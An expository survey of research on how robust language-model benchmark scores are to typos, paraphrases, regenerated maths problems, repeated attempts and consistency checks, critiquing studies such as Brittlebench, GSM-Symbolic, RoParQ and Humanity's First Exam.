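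Word-level perturbations lowered HumanEval scores almost to zero, from 37.20% to 0.92% for Qwen-32B and from 47.56% to 1.83% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which are not valid code. These drops are poor evidence of weak reasoning, because a HumanEval question includes the beginning of the program that the model has to finish, and a space inside a name there is a programming error. The perturbation therefore does not preserve the meaning of a HumanEval question, though it may preserve the meaning of an ordinary English one.

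Padding lowered Qwen-32B's score on GSM8K from 65.05% to 20.47%, but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's by less than 5 points. Augmentation raised Llama's score by 11.83 points. A perturbation can thus change which model seems better at school maths without changing the problems.

### When rankings change

A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models whose internal numbers are public) in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, and some of the models had almost the same accuracy to begin with.

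Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, better shows the size of the changes. With six models, it falls to 0.94 if two neighbours swap and to 0.66 if the leader drops to fourth. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for new lines. Most perturbations therefore changed the ranking by the equivalent of one to three swaps between neighbours, and only padding regularly changed it more.

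The way Romanou and colleagues scored the models mattered more than any of these perturbations. In March, they scored open-weight models by the probability they assigned to each option. In the October revision, the instructions let a model reason in writing before answering. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the unaltered questions was 54.76% in the March results and 81.53% in the October ones. Llama-3.3-70B led the six models in March and came fourth in October, and the rank correlation between the two sets of averages is only 0.14. The correlations for individual perturbations are the same in both versions, so the 63% figure probably comes from the March scores.

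Two other studies found more stable rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions with changed words or grammar. Both compared rankings before and after the changes using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If 95% of pairs keep their order, τ is 0.9. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks in the first study, and 0.98 when Kostić and colleagues replaced words in MMLU questions.

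The choice of models explains much of the difference. Lunardi's models averaged from 24% to 87% accuracy, and a loss of a few points can't reverse a gap that large. The six Brittlebench models' averages ranged only from 47% to 58% in March. Kostić and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer in a passage, 19 of the 23 models scored between 85 and 95 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. Changing the grammar lowered those scores by only 2.7 points on average, but τ fell to 0.87.

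### Disagreements about paraphrases

Studies of reworded questions seem to disagree about how much harm rewording does:

| Study | Who rewrote the questions | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-4o | The question | Opus 4.5 loses at most 0.38 points, GPT-5 at most 5.66 |
| Lunardi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | The question, in five ways | 15–30% of questions get more than one answer |
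| Kostić and colleagues, new words | Llama-3.3-70B | The question and the answer options | MMLU accuracy falls by 7.72 points on average |
| Kostić and colleagues, new grammar | Llama-3.3-70B, guided by a grammar program | Sentence structure | MMLU accuracy falls by 1.64 points on average |

Lunardi's result can occur alongside small drops in accuracy because it counts changed answers, and changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right in an accuracy score. Each model also answered each question six times, once for the original and once for each of five paraphrases. This gave its answers more chances to change than in the results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which compare the original with one paraphrase at a time.

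Lunardi and colleagues also report that accuracy fell, but they mainly count how many models did worse. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on random mixtures of original and reworded ones. Only five had original scores within the middle half of their scores on those mixtures. With thousands of questions, that middle half is likely to be less than a percentage point wide, so a very small drop in accuracy could put a model's original score outside it.

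The check that Lunardi and colleagues ran on their paraphrases was weak. They found that models gave a larger number of different answers as more paraphrases were added, and they took this steady rise as a sign that the paraphrases were sound. Paraphrases that changed the meaning would cause the same rise. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which may have caused such changes. More than a quarter of the questions came from HellaSwag, where a model is given the beginning of a description and has to choose the most likely ending. A paraphrase that completes the description may already contain an ending. Lunardi and colleagues say that the paraphrases need further checking by hand.

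Smaller models with lower accuracy also tended to be more consistent, probably because some ignored the question. Six of the 34 models averaged 24% accuracy and had nearly identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were more consistent. In another test, the models reasoned five times about each question and gave their most common answer. Accuracy usually rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%.

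Another likely cause of the large drop that Kostić and colleagues found with new words is that some substitutions changed the names of theories. In their example, a question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theories might not recognise the new names. The grammar changes in the same example left the options alone, so the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points doesn't show that models rely more on words than on grammar. Janeiro's team had already shown that rewording the options alone can change a model's accuracy.

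The similar losses among stronger models also suggest that the new words damaged some questions. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU questions lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, regardless of size or maker. Every competent model would lose about the same amount if the new words made a fixed share of questions unanswerable. The smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% before the changes and slightly more after them. This could explain why the drop grew with model size, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that larger models are less robust on MMLU.

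An earlier result appears to contradict Brittlebench. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrases lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than superficial changes did, on all three of their datasets. However, their superficial changes included different capitals and punctuation, which are much milder than typos in half of the words. The mildest word-level change in Brittlebench fits their finding, since spaces around punctuation hurt Opus 4.5's performance less than the most harmful paraphrase did. Whether typos do more harm than paraphrases therefore depends on the amount of each.

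Consistency also depends on the kind of rewording. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi et al., 2026) found that many models said "yes" more often when a yes-or-no question included a phrase that invited agreement. The models were especially inconsistent when a question was rewritten to use an antonym. General instructions to paraphrase seldom produce either change, so a model can do well on GPT-4o's paraphrases and still be easily swayed by leading questions.

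Paraphrases by language models may also be unusually easy to answer. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o might reword questions in more standard English, or that models might do better on text written by a model. RoBERTa's lower consistency on most of the human rewordings in the previous section also suggests that model-written paraphrases may be easier.

### RoParQ's selected questions

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a benchmark from questions that a model had already answered inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each reworded questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, giving three wordings per question. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each wording with the options in eight different orders. Choi counted a wording as passed only if all eight answers were right, and kept a question only if Llama passed one or two of its three wordings. About a third of the questions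 qualified (10,274 of 31,610).

The benchmark's measure, XParaCon, starts from how much a model's accuracy varies across the three wordings of each question:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings)

An average standard deviation of 0.25 gives a score of 2, and 0.125 gives 3, so each extra point means half the variation. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 3.43 (a standard deviation of about 0.09), and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, 2.19 (about 0.22).

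The selection makes Llama-3.1-8B look bad, for the same reason that AdvGLUE may be unfair to its surrogate models. Llama scored below Mistral-7B (2.66) in consistency, although it was more accurate (78.1% compared with 69.7%). Other models may be consistent on these questions and inconsistent on ones that Choi discarded. RoParQ is useful for comparing models on a hard set, but it can't show how often paraphrasing changes answers to ordinary questions. Claude and Gemini may also have an advantage, because they wrote two thirds of the wordings.

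Choi also trained small models to restate each question and check that their answer stayed the same. On maths problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon score from 1.92 to 2.32 but lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 68.5%.

### Different perturbations with the same name

Studies differ in what they count as typos. HELM used common misspellings, whereas Brittlebench alters about half of the words at random. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) has two typo functions, one that makes random changes to characters and one that imitates human slips such as hitting a neighbouring key. In Tran's tests, the imitation typos lowered accuracy on a set of ARC questions by an average of 2.30 points. Brittlebench's typos lowered the scores of Opus 4.5 by 4.28 points and GPT-5 by 9.32 points. The models, questions and typos all differ between the two studies, so these figures don't show which of them caused the larger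 drops in Brittlebench.

The tool is meant to solve this problem. It defines 68 perturbations and applies one at a time. For those that don't need a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always give the same result. It can also run ten of Brittlebench's perturbations using the original code. A tester who combines perturbations still needs to record their order, because capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

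Checks on meaning are no easier to compare. Llama-3.3-70B classified 74% of Tran's word-level perturbations as having the same meaning as the original text. GPT-5 classified 99.8% of Brittlebench's riskiest word-level examples as keeping the same answer, which is a less strict test. Tran's figure also comes from only six original texts and a different list of perturbations.

Some of Tran's harmless-looking perturbations caused errors. One model correctly answered that skin is best described as flexible, then chose "brittle" when the question read "Whaft best describeSS skin?" Another perturbation replaced words with similar ones, such as "of" with "off". It lowered accuracy on 1,172 questions by an average of only 0.85 points, or about ten questions, yet changed around fifty answers for each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, about thirty became wrong and twenty became right.

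Shared code would make the perturbations comparable, but testers would still need to use the same prompts and scoring, which can also change the results. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unperturbed questions, for example, rose by 27 points from the first version of Brittlebench to the second.

### What random perturbations miss

A random typo usually falls in a word that has little effect on the model's answer, whereas an attack searches for the changes that do the most damage. TextFooler, for example, lowered BERT's accuracy far less when it chose at random which words to replace. A benchmark that uses only random changes would miss most of the weakness the full attack found.

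Brittlebench reports the worst perturbation in each group, but this doesn't make up for the problem, because it picks one perturbation for all the questions and different questions may fail under different ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and each of six perturbations makes it fail on a different five. The worst perturbation lowers accuracy by 5 points, but the model answers only 70 questions correctly under all six. HELM takes the worst version of each question and would report the 30-point drop, so its results will tend to look worse than Brittlebench's even for the same model. An attacker could lower accuracy further by choosing which letter to change in each question.

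FormatSpread is closer to an attack because it searches for the worst layout, but it tries only layouts that an ordinary user might choose and applies each one to a whole task. A search without these limits could find worse layouts. Someone who wants a model to fail can also keep rewording a request until it does, and a small average drop in performance under random typos is weak evidence of how many attempts that would take.

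## Regenerated problems and repeated runs

A model that has memorised a published question may still recognise it when it contains a typo, and the memorised answer will be correct. Benchmark makers can make the memorised answer wrong by changing the details of a problem while keeping the method for solving it. They can also ask exactly the same question several times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

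### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the school maths benchmark GSM8K into templates. In one of their problems, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to find the price of a 60-minute call. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = 31 dollars. A template for this problem might look like this:

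A call from a {place} costs {p} dollars a minute for the first {m} minutes and {q} dollars a minute after that. How much does a {t}-minute call cost?

Answer: m·p + (t − m)·q, where t > m and q < p

A program then draws new details. If it draws a hotel, *p* = 0.90, *q* = 0.40, *m* = 20 and *t* = 70, the answer is 18 + 20 = 38 dollars. Many templates need a further condition to make the answer a whole number.

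The researchers checked that the original details fit each template and gave the original answer. They also read ten random versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

GSM-Symbolic generated 50 versions of each of its 100 math problem templates, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions. It tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview. The models normally picked the most probable next word each time, so that random word choice would not affect the results. Scores still varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

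Chance can produce gaps of this size because each set has only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its highest and lowest scores on 50 such sets will typically differ by about 18 points. If it always solves half the templates and solves the other half 60% of the time, the difference will typically be about 16 points, so the results don't show that some sets were unusually hard. The variation does show that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, because a model that always solved or always failed each template would get the same score on every set.

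### Why scores fall on regenerated problems

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was above the middle of the scores on the regenerated sets. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, and larger for Gemma2-9B, Mathstral-7B and the Phi-3 models. A drop like this has several possible causes, and each needs a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
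|---|---|
| The model memorised the originals | Original problems and newly written ones of equal difficulty |
| The new numbers make the arithmetic harder | The bare calculations from both versions, without the story |
| The model is sensitive to surface details | Two regenerated versions with different names and the same numbers |

Mirzadeh and colleagues changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, models scored close to their results on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more and made them vary more. This suggests that names cause little of the drop, but the effect of the numbers could come from memorisation or harder arithmetic. A memorised answer would still be correct after a name change but not after a number change, and new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

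Some evidence suggests that harder arithmetic does not explain the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to the ranges in GSM8K and checked that models could still calculate accurately with them. The drops were also uneven. If the new sums were much harder, a small model like Llama3-8B should have lost accuracy too, but it hardly did. Memorisation is therefore a likely explanation for at least some of the models with larger drops, as the researchers also suggest.

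The figure of 21 out of 25 adds less support than it seems to, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most of the models would have done better on them. Newly written problems would be a cleaner test. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention one such set, GSM1K, which matches GSM8K in style and complexity, but its makers had not released it to other researchers.

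Scores still varied somewhat between sets when only the names differed, and neither memorised answers nor harder sums can explain that variation.

Some versions add conditions to the problem. If the price of the phone call falls again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, the 60-minute call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. If bills over $10 also get a 25% discount, it costs $18. Each added condition lowered accuracy by more than the last. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, because the number of steps grows only steadily. But the third price adds a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition, and they acknowledge that one condition doesn't always mean one more step. Harder problems would also lower the scores of a model that reasons.

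### An irrelevant clause

Another set of problems, GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

This is an invariance test, because the answer is 190 with or without the extra detail. Adding the detail lowered performance much more than changing names and numbers did. Phi-3-mini's performance fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues then added to the prompt eight solved versions of the same problem that left out the irrelevant detail. Some of the stronger models did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot.

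School problems rarely contain numbers that the solver should ignore, so a model may have learned to use every number it sees. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a similar explanation. Using every number is a fault when a user's question contains irrelevant facts, but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

Their broader hypothesis was that language models of the time could not reason logically and only imitated steps from their training data. That hypothesis describes current models poorly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) point to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their benchmark also shows that models this capable can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

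### pass@k and pass^k

When a model attempts the same task several times, researchers may measure pass@k, the chance that it succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts, or pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for AI agents that deal with simulated customers. Even leading agents such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

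The measure remains in use for agents. *CAST* (2026), a method for training them to use software tools, calculates it from the number of trials *n* and the number of successes *c*. With C(*a*, *b*) as the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the usual estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets a question right in five out of six attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 83%. Any four of those attempts include at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four are all successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

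A benchmark averages these values over all its tasks. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% on both pass@4 and pass^4. A model that has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt has the same single-attempt accuracy, but its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. pass^k is like worst-case accuracy, except that it uses repeated attempts at the same task instead of altered versions.

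### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026. It combines repeated attempts with varied questions, all meant to be easy for people. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 families include pictures and 57 are text only. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

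The main score is family pass^4, which gives a model credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, from four attempts at each of the four questions. The researchers collected six answers to every question, without web search or code. The usual way to score a family would then be to calculate pass^4 for each question and multiply the four results. The published scores fit this method, since the top score of 92.4% would equal 125.7 of the 136 families, which is not a whole number.

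Here is an invented family in which a model counts mugs in four pictures:

| Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right 6 times | right 6 times | says 4 every time |
| 4 | right 6 times | right 6 times | says 4 every time |
| 6 | right 6 times | right 5 times | says 4 every time |
| 3 | right 6 times | right 6 times | says 4 every time |
| **Single-attempt accuracy** | 100% | 96% | 50% |
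| **Credit for the family** | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Model B loses two thirds of the credit for one mistake in 24 answers. Model C is perfectly consistent but gets no credit. The variants can have different correct answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model is reliably right, not whether it gives the same answer each time. Gardner's contrast sets are similar in that a model that always answers "yes" fails them too.

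Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Because the test used only 136 families, Astra's family pass^4 score has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points either way.

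Astra's score is better than its single-attempt accuracy would suggest. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. Most of its errors must therefore fall in a few families, and it is very reliable on the rest.

Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once. The top five models all scored 100%. The difference between the two scores, which they call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst. They interpret a wide gap as a sign that a model has an ability but does not always use it. That is probably right for many questions, but repeated attempts also reward guessing. A model that can't tell whether a picture shows four mugs or five, and picks each number half the time, has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

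### How the exam chose its questions

The researchers started from social media posts about AI models failing at simple tasks. They used these and other examples to define 23 basic abilities, then wrote new questions for each. (The final benchmark covers 20 of them.) Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong.

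Each seed question also had to draw at least one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four by each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite). This filter is much milder than AdvGLUE's, which kept most attacks only if they fooled three models, but it still removes nearly all of the questions that are truly easy for models. A question that all five models get right 98% of the time has a 33% chance of passing, compared with 2% for one they get right 99.9% of the time. The scores therefore don't estimate the failure rate on ordinary easy questions, which is probably much lower.

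The panel may also have affected the ranking. Four of its five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the benchmark may contain more questions that are hard for those companies' models. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, OpenAI's models would have a small advantage.

People made mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters answered each seed question in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models all scored higher on single attempts, although their figures also include the variants. A person with 90.8% accuracy would often get at least one of 16 answers wrong, so a model that fails a family isn't necessarily less dependable than a person.

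### Errors in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% from miscounting objects. Visual errors are common partly because 58% of the prompts contain pictures. But if pictures were no harder than text, those prompts would account for only about 58% of the errors, so the figures imply that models were wrong on picture questions at least about twice as often as on text questions.

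Giving a model more time to reason also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture at the start, because careful reasoning about the wrong number of mugs still gives the wrong answer. The filter may have added to the imbalance, since it favoured problems that were difficult for the five panel models in May and June 2026.

Google DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private so that models can't train on them and memorise the answers. As a result, outsiders can't check most of the answer key. The perfect family pass@4 scores are some evidence that the key has few errors, because the top models would have been unlikely to match many wrong answers.

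The company is also running a competition until December 15 for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and winning entries may influence later versions of the exam. If they do, a model could score lower on a new version only because the questions were chosen to be hard for newer models.

### Public chatbots over ten weeks

All of these tests use fixed questions under controlled conditions, but *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how public chatbots behaved over time. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then manually assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

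They used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They defined a consistent chatbot as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when someone asks the question in different ways. The wording can change, which matters because a chatbot can express the same fact in many sentences.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. Other faults were more common. Several chatbots gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some presented old information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure.

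A changed answer is harder to interpret in Full Fact's results than in Humanity's First Exam, because the company may have updated the model between Sunday and Monday, or the chatbot may have found a different web page. The results show what users encountered, but not how much of the variation came from the model itself. Twenty-two chosen questions are also too few to estimate how often chatbots contradict themselves in general.

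The correct answer can also change. If the government raises a benefit payment in the fifth week, a chatbot that gives the old figure for all ten weeks is consistent but wrong half the time. Full Fact catches this error with a separate criterion for timeliness.

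## Open-ended answers and agents

Most of the tests described so far compare letters, labels or numbers, so a program can easily check whether two answers match. Chatbots usually answer in sentences, and AI agents respond by doing things, such as cancelling a booking. To count flips in these cases, testers need a rule for when two responses agree.

### When two answers agree

Suppose a model gives these answers to three wordings of a question about whether a museum is open on Mondays:

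- A: The museum is open on Mondays.
- B: The museum is not open on Mondays.
- C: Yes, visitors can go in that day.

A and C agree but have no words in common. A and B contradict each other, although B contains every word of A. Here is how four common methods compare them (only the word overlap is calculated, and the rest is what each method typically gives):

| Method | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
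| Word overlap | 92% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity | High | Often lower |
| Entailment | Contradiction | Each implies the other, if the method sees the question |
| Judge model | Different | Same |

Word overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, which for A and B is 12/13. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares two texts word by word, using an embedding of each word that depends on the words around it.

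Embeddings handle synonyms better than word overlap does, but adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its embedding. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, show an example in which BLEURT-20, a model trained to score a text against a reference, gave a negated sentence 0.67, where a perfect match scores about 1. They then trained an embedding model on pairs of negated and reworded sentences. Its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 on one test, but its average score on document search fell from 43.1 to 36.1. A consistency test must separate a sentence from its negation, even though a search engine should treat the two as closely related.

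An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, and testers usually run it in both directions. "The museum is open every day" implies "The museum is open on Mondays", but the reverse isn't true. These answers are compatible but not equivalent, so the tester has to decide whether they count as consistent. Testers can give a judge model the question, both answers and instructions for such cases, but any mistakes it makes will affect the consistency score.

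### Raj's measure of semantic consistency

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, start from the pairwise agreement that Elazar and colleagues used for single words. They replace the exact match with any function *f* that scores how well two answers agree:

consistency = Σ_{i≠j} f(yᵢ, yⱼ) / (n(n − 1))

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the answers to *n* wordings of a question. The sum includes each pair in both orders, because one answer can imply another without the reverse being true. For the answers A, B and "The museum is open every day", only one of the six ordered pairs is an implication, so consistency is 17%. If *f* instead accepts any pair that doesn't conflict, two of the six pass and consistency is 33%.

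Raj and colleagues tested several versions of *f* on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Programs generated 8,956 rewordings, and a paraphrase detector trained on PAWS, followed by a manual check, reduced these to 3,962. The models were small OPT models and, on a sample of 100 questions, the much larger GPT-3. Three volunteers also labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent:

| Agreement function | Correlation with the volunteers | OPT-2.7B's consistency | GPT-3's consistency |
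|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 27.4% | 42.5% |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 0.32 | 11.6% | 30.4% |
| Shared names | 0.15 | 11.1% | 19.8% |

The same OPT-2.7B answers are 90% consistent by one method and 12% by another, so scores from studies that use different methods can't be compared. BERTScore barely separates the two models. Raj and colleagues point out that it measures similarity, and two similar answers can still be inconsistent.

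Consistency also depends on how a model picks its words. When OPT-2.7B chose words partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one, its consistency, measured by entailment, fell from 27.4% to 6.6%.

Raj and colleagues also conclude that accuracy and consistency are uncorrelated. They based their correlations only on the answers of OPT-2.7B, a weak model, to questions designed to catch misconceptions. Among the models tested, however, GPT-3 scored highest on both accuracy and consistency.

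A follow-up, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), adds an entropy measure that groups answers by meaning. The entropy is zero when all answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

### Correct answers lost and gained

If an answer key exists, testers can grade each free-text answer and compare the grades instead of the answers themselves. Faghih and colleagues did this in the study that found many answers had changed even though accuracy changed only slightly.

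The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to write the rewordings. They prompted it to change either the structure, such as by reordering clauses or switching between active and passive voice, or the tone, such as to formal, casual or inquisitive. They discarded any rewording that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. The rest had to pass a judge model's check and an entailment check in each direction. Human reviewers read about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

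The 13 models were four from OpenAI, up to GPT-4.1, and nine open Llama and Qwen models. All are well behind today's best. For maths, a program compared the numbers and treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. For factual questions, four judge models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges.

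The table compares a model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. "Lost" is the share of originally correct answers that were no longer correct, and "gained" is the share of the other answers that became correct. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Correct on original | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
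| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 2.0% | 17.2% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 12.5% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 6.1% | 23.3% |

The two rates have different denominators. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 1.9% of about 912 correct answers (17) and gained 22.4% of about 58 wrong ones (13). On SimpleQA, it lost about 45 and gained about 46, so its score changed by one question out of 1,040.

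When a model stops answering a question correctly after it is reworded, the model may have declined to answer rather than given a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, rewording raised the share of questions that GPT-4o did not attempt from 55.8% to 65.6% and lowered its share of incorrect answers from 24.4% to 18.1%. Much of GPT-4o's inconsistency on this benchmark was in whether it answered at all.

Some of the changes may also come from faulty rewordings. When GPT-5 had to approve each GSM8K rewording as well, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 changed between right and wrong fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.66% to 1.35%. Faghih and colleagues say that their conclusions survive the stricter filter. They do for weaker models, whose rates hardly moved, but for these two a third to a half of the measured instability disappeared. (The stricter set also had slightly fewer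 rewordings per question.)

The paper's figures for worst-case accuracy on GSM8K are less certain, because it gives the share of problems that GPT-4.1 solved in every wording as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another.

Faghih and colleagues also asked models to reword each question before answering. Six of seven models then gave more correct answers on SimpleQA, which the researchers attribute to better use of what the models already know. But GPT-3.5's correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so rewording mainly made it guess more often.

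### Checks that need no answer key

Nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether a model's answers are logically consistent. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of winning can't be higher than its chance of surviving that stage. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, though the test can't show which.

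Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten such rules. These are four of them, with the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini on questions from forecasting websites:

| Relation | Requirement | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% |
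| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% |

In one of their examples, a model gives Trump a 50% chance of being elected president and someone other than Trump a 70% chance. Exactly one of these must happen, but the forecasts add up to 120%. Suppose the model was willing to buy a ticket on each outcome, at 50 cents and 70 cents, that paid $1 if that outcome happened. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 whoever won, and keep 20 cents.

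Paleka and colleagues use this kind of guaranteed profit as their measure, but in a simulated market where prices move as the trader trades. If *p* is the forecast for an event and *q* the forecast for its negation, the profit is:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.5 and 0.7, the square roots are 0.387 and 0.592, and V is 0.043. A pair fails the test if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but V is then 0.057. The higher value makes sense because the model has given the same event both a 1% and an 11% chance.

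Fluri and colleagues used the simple gap instead and counted only gaps above 20 points as strong violations. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs, which can't be compared with o1-mini's 58% because Fluri and colleagues' threshold is much more lenient.

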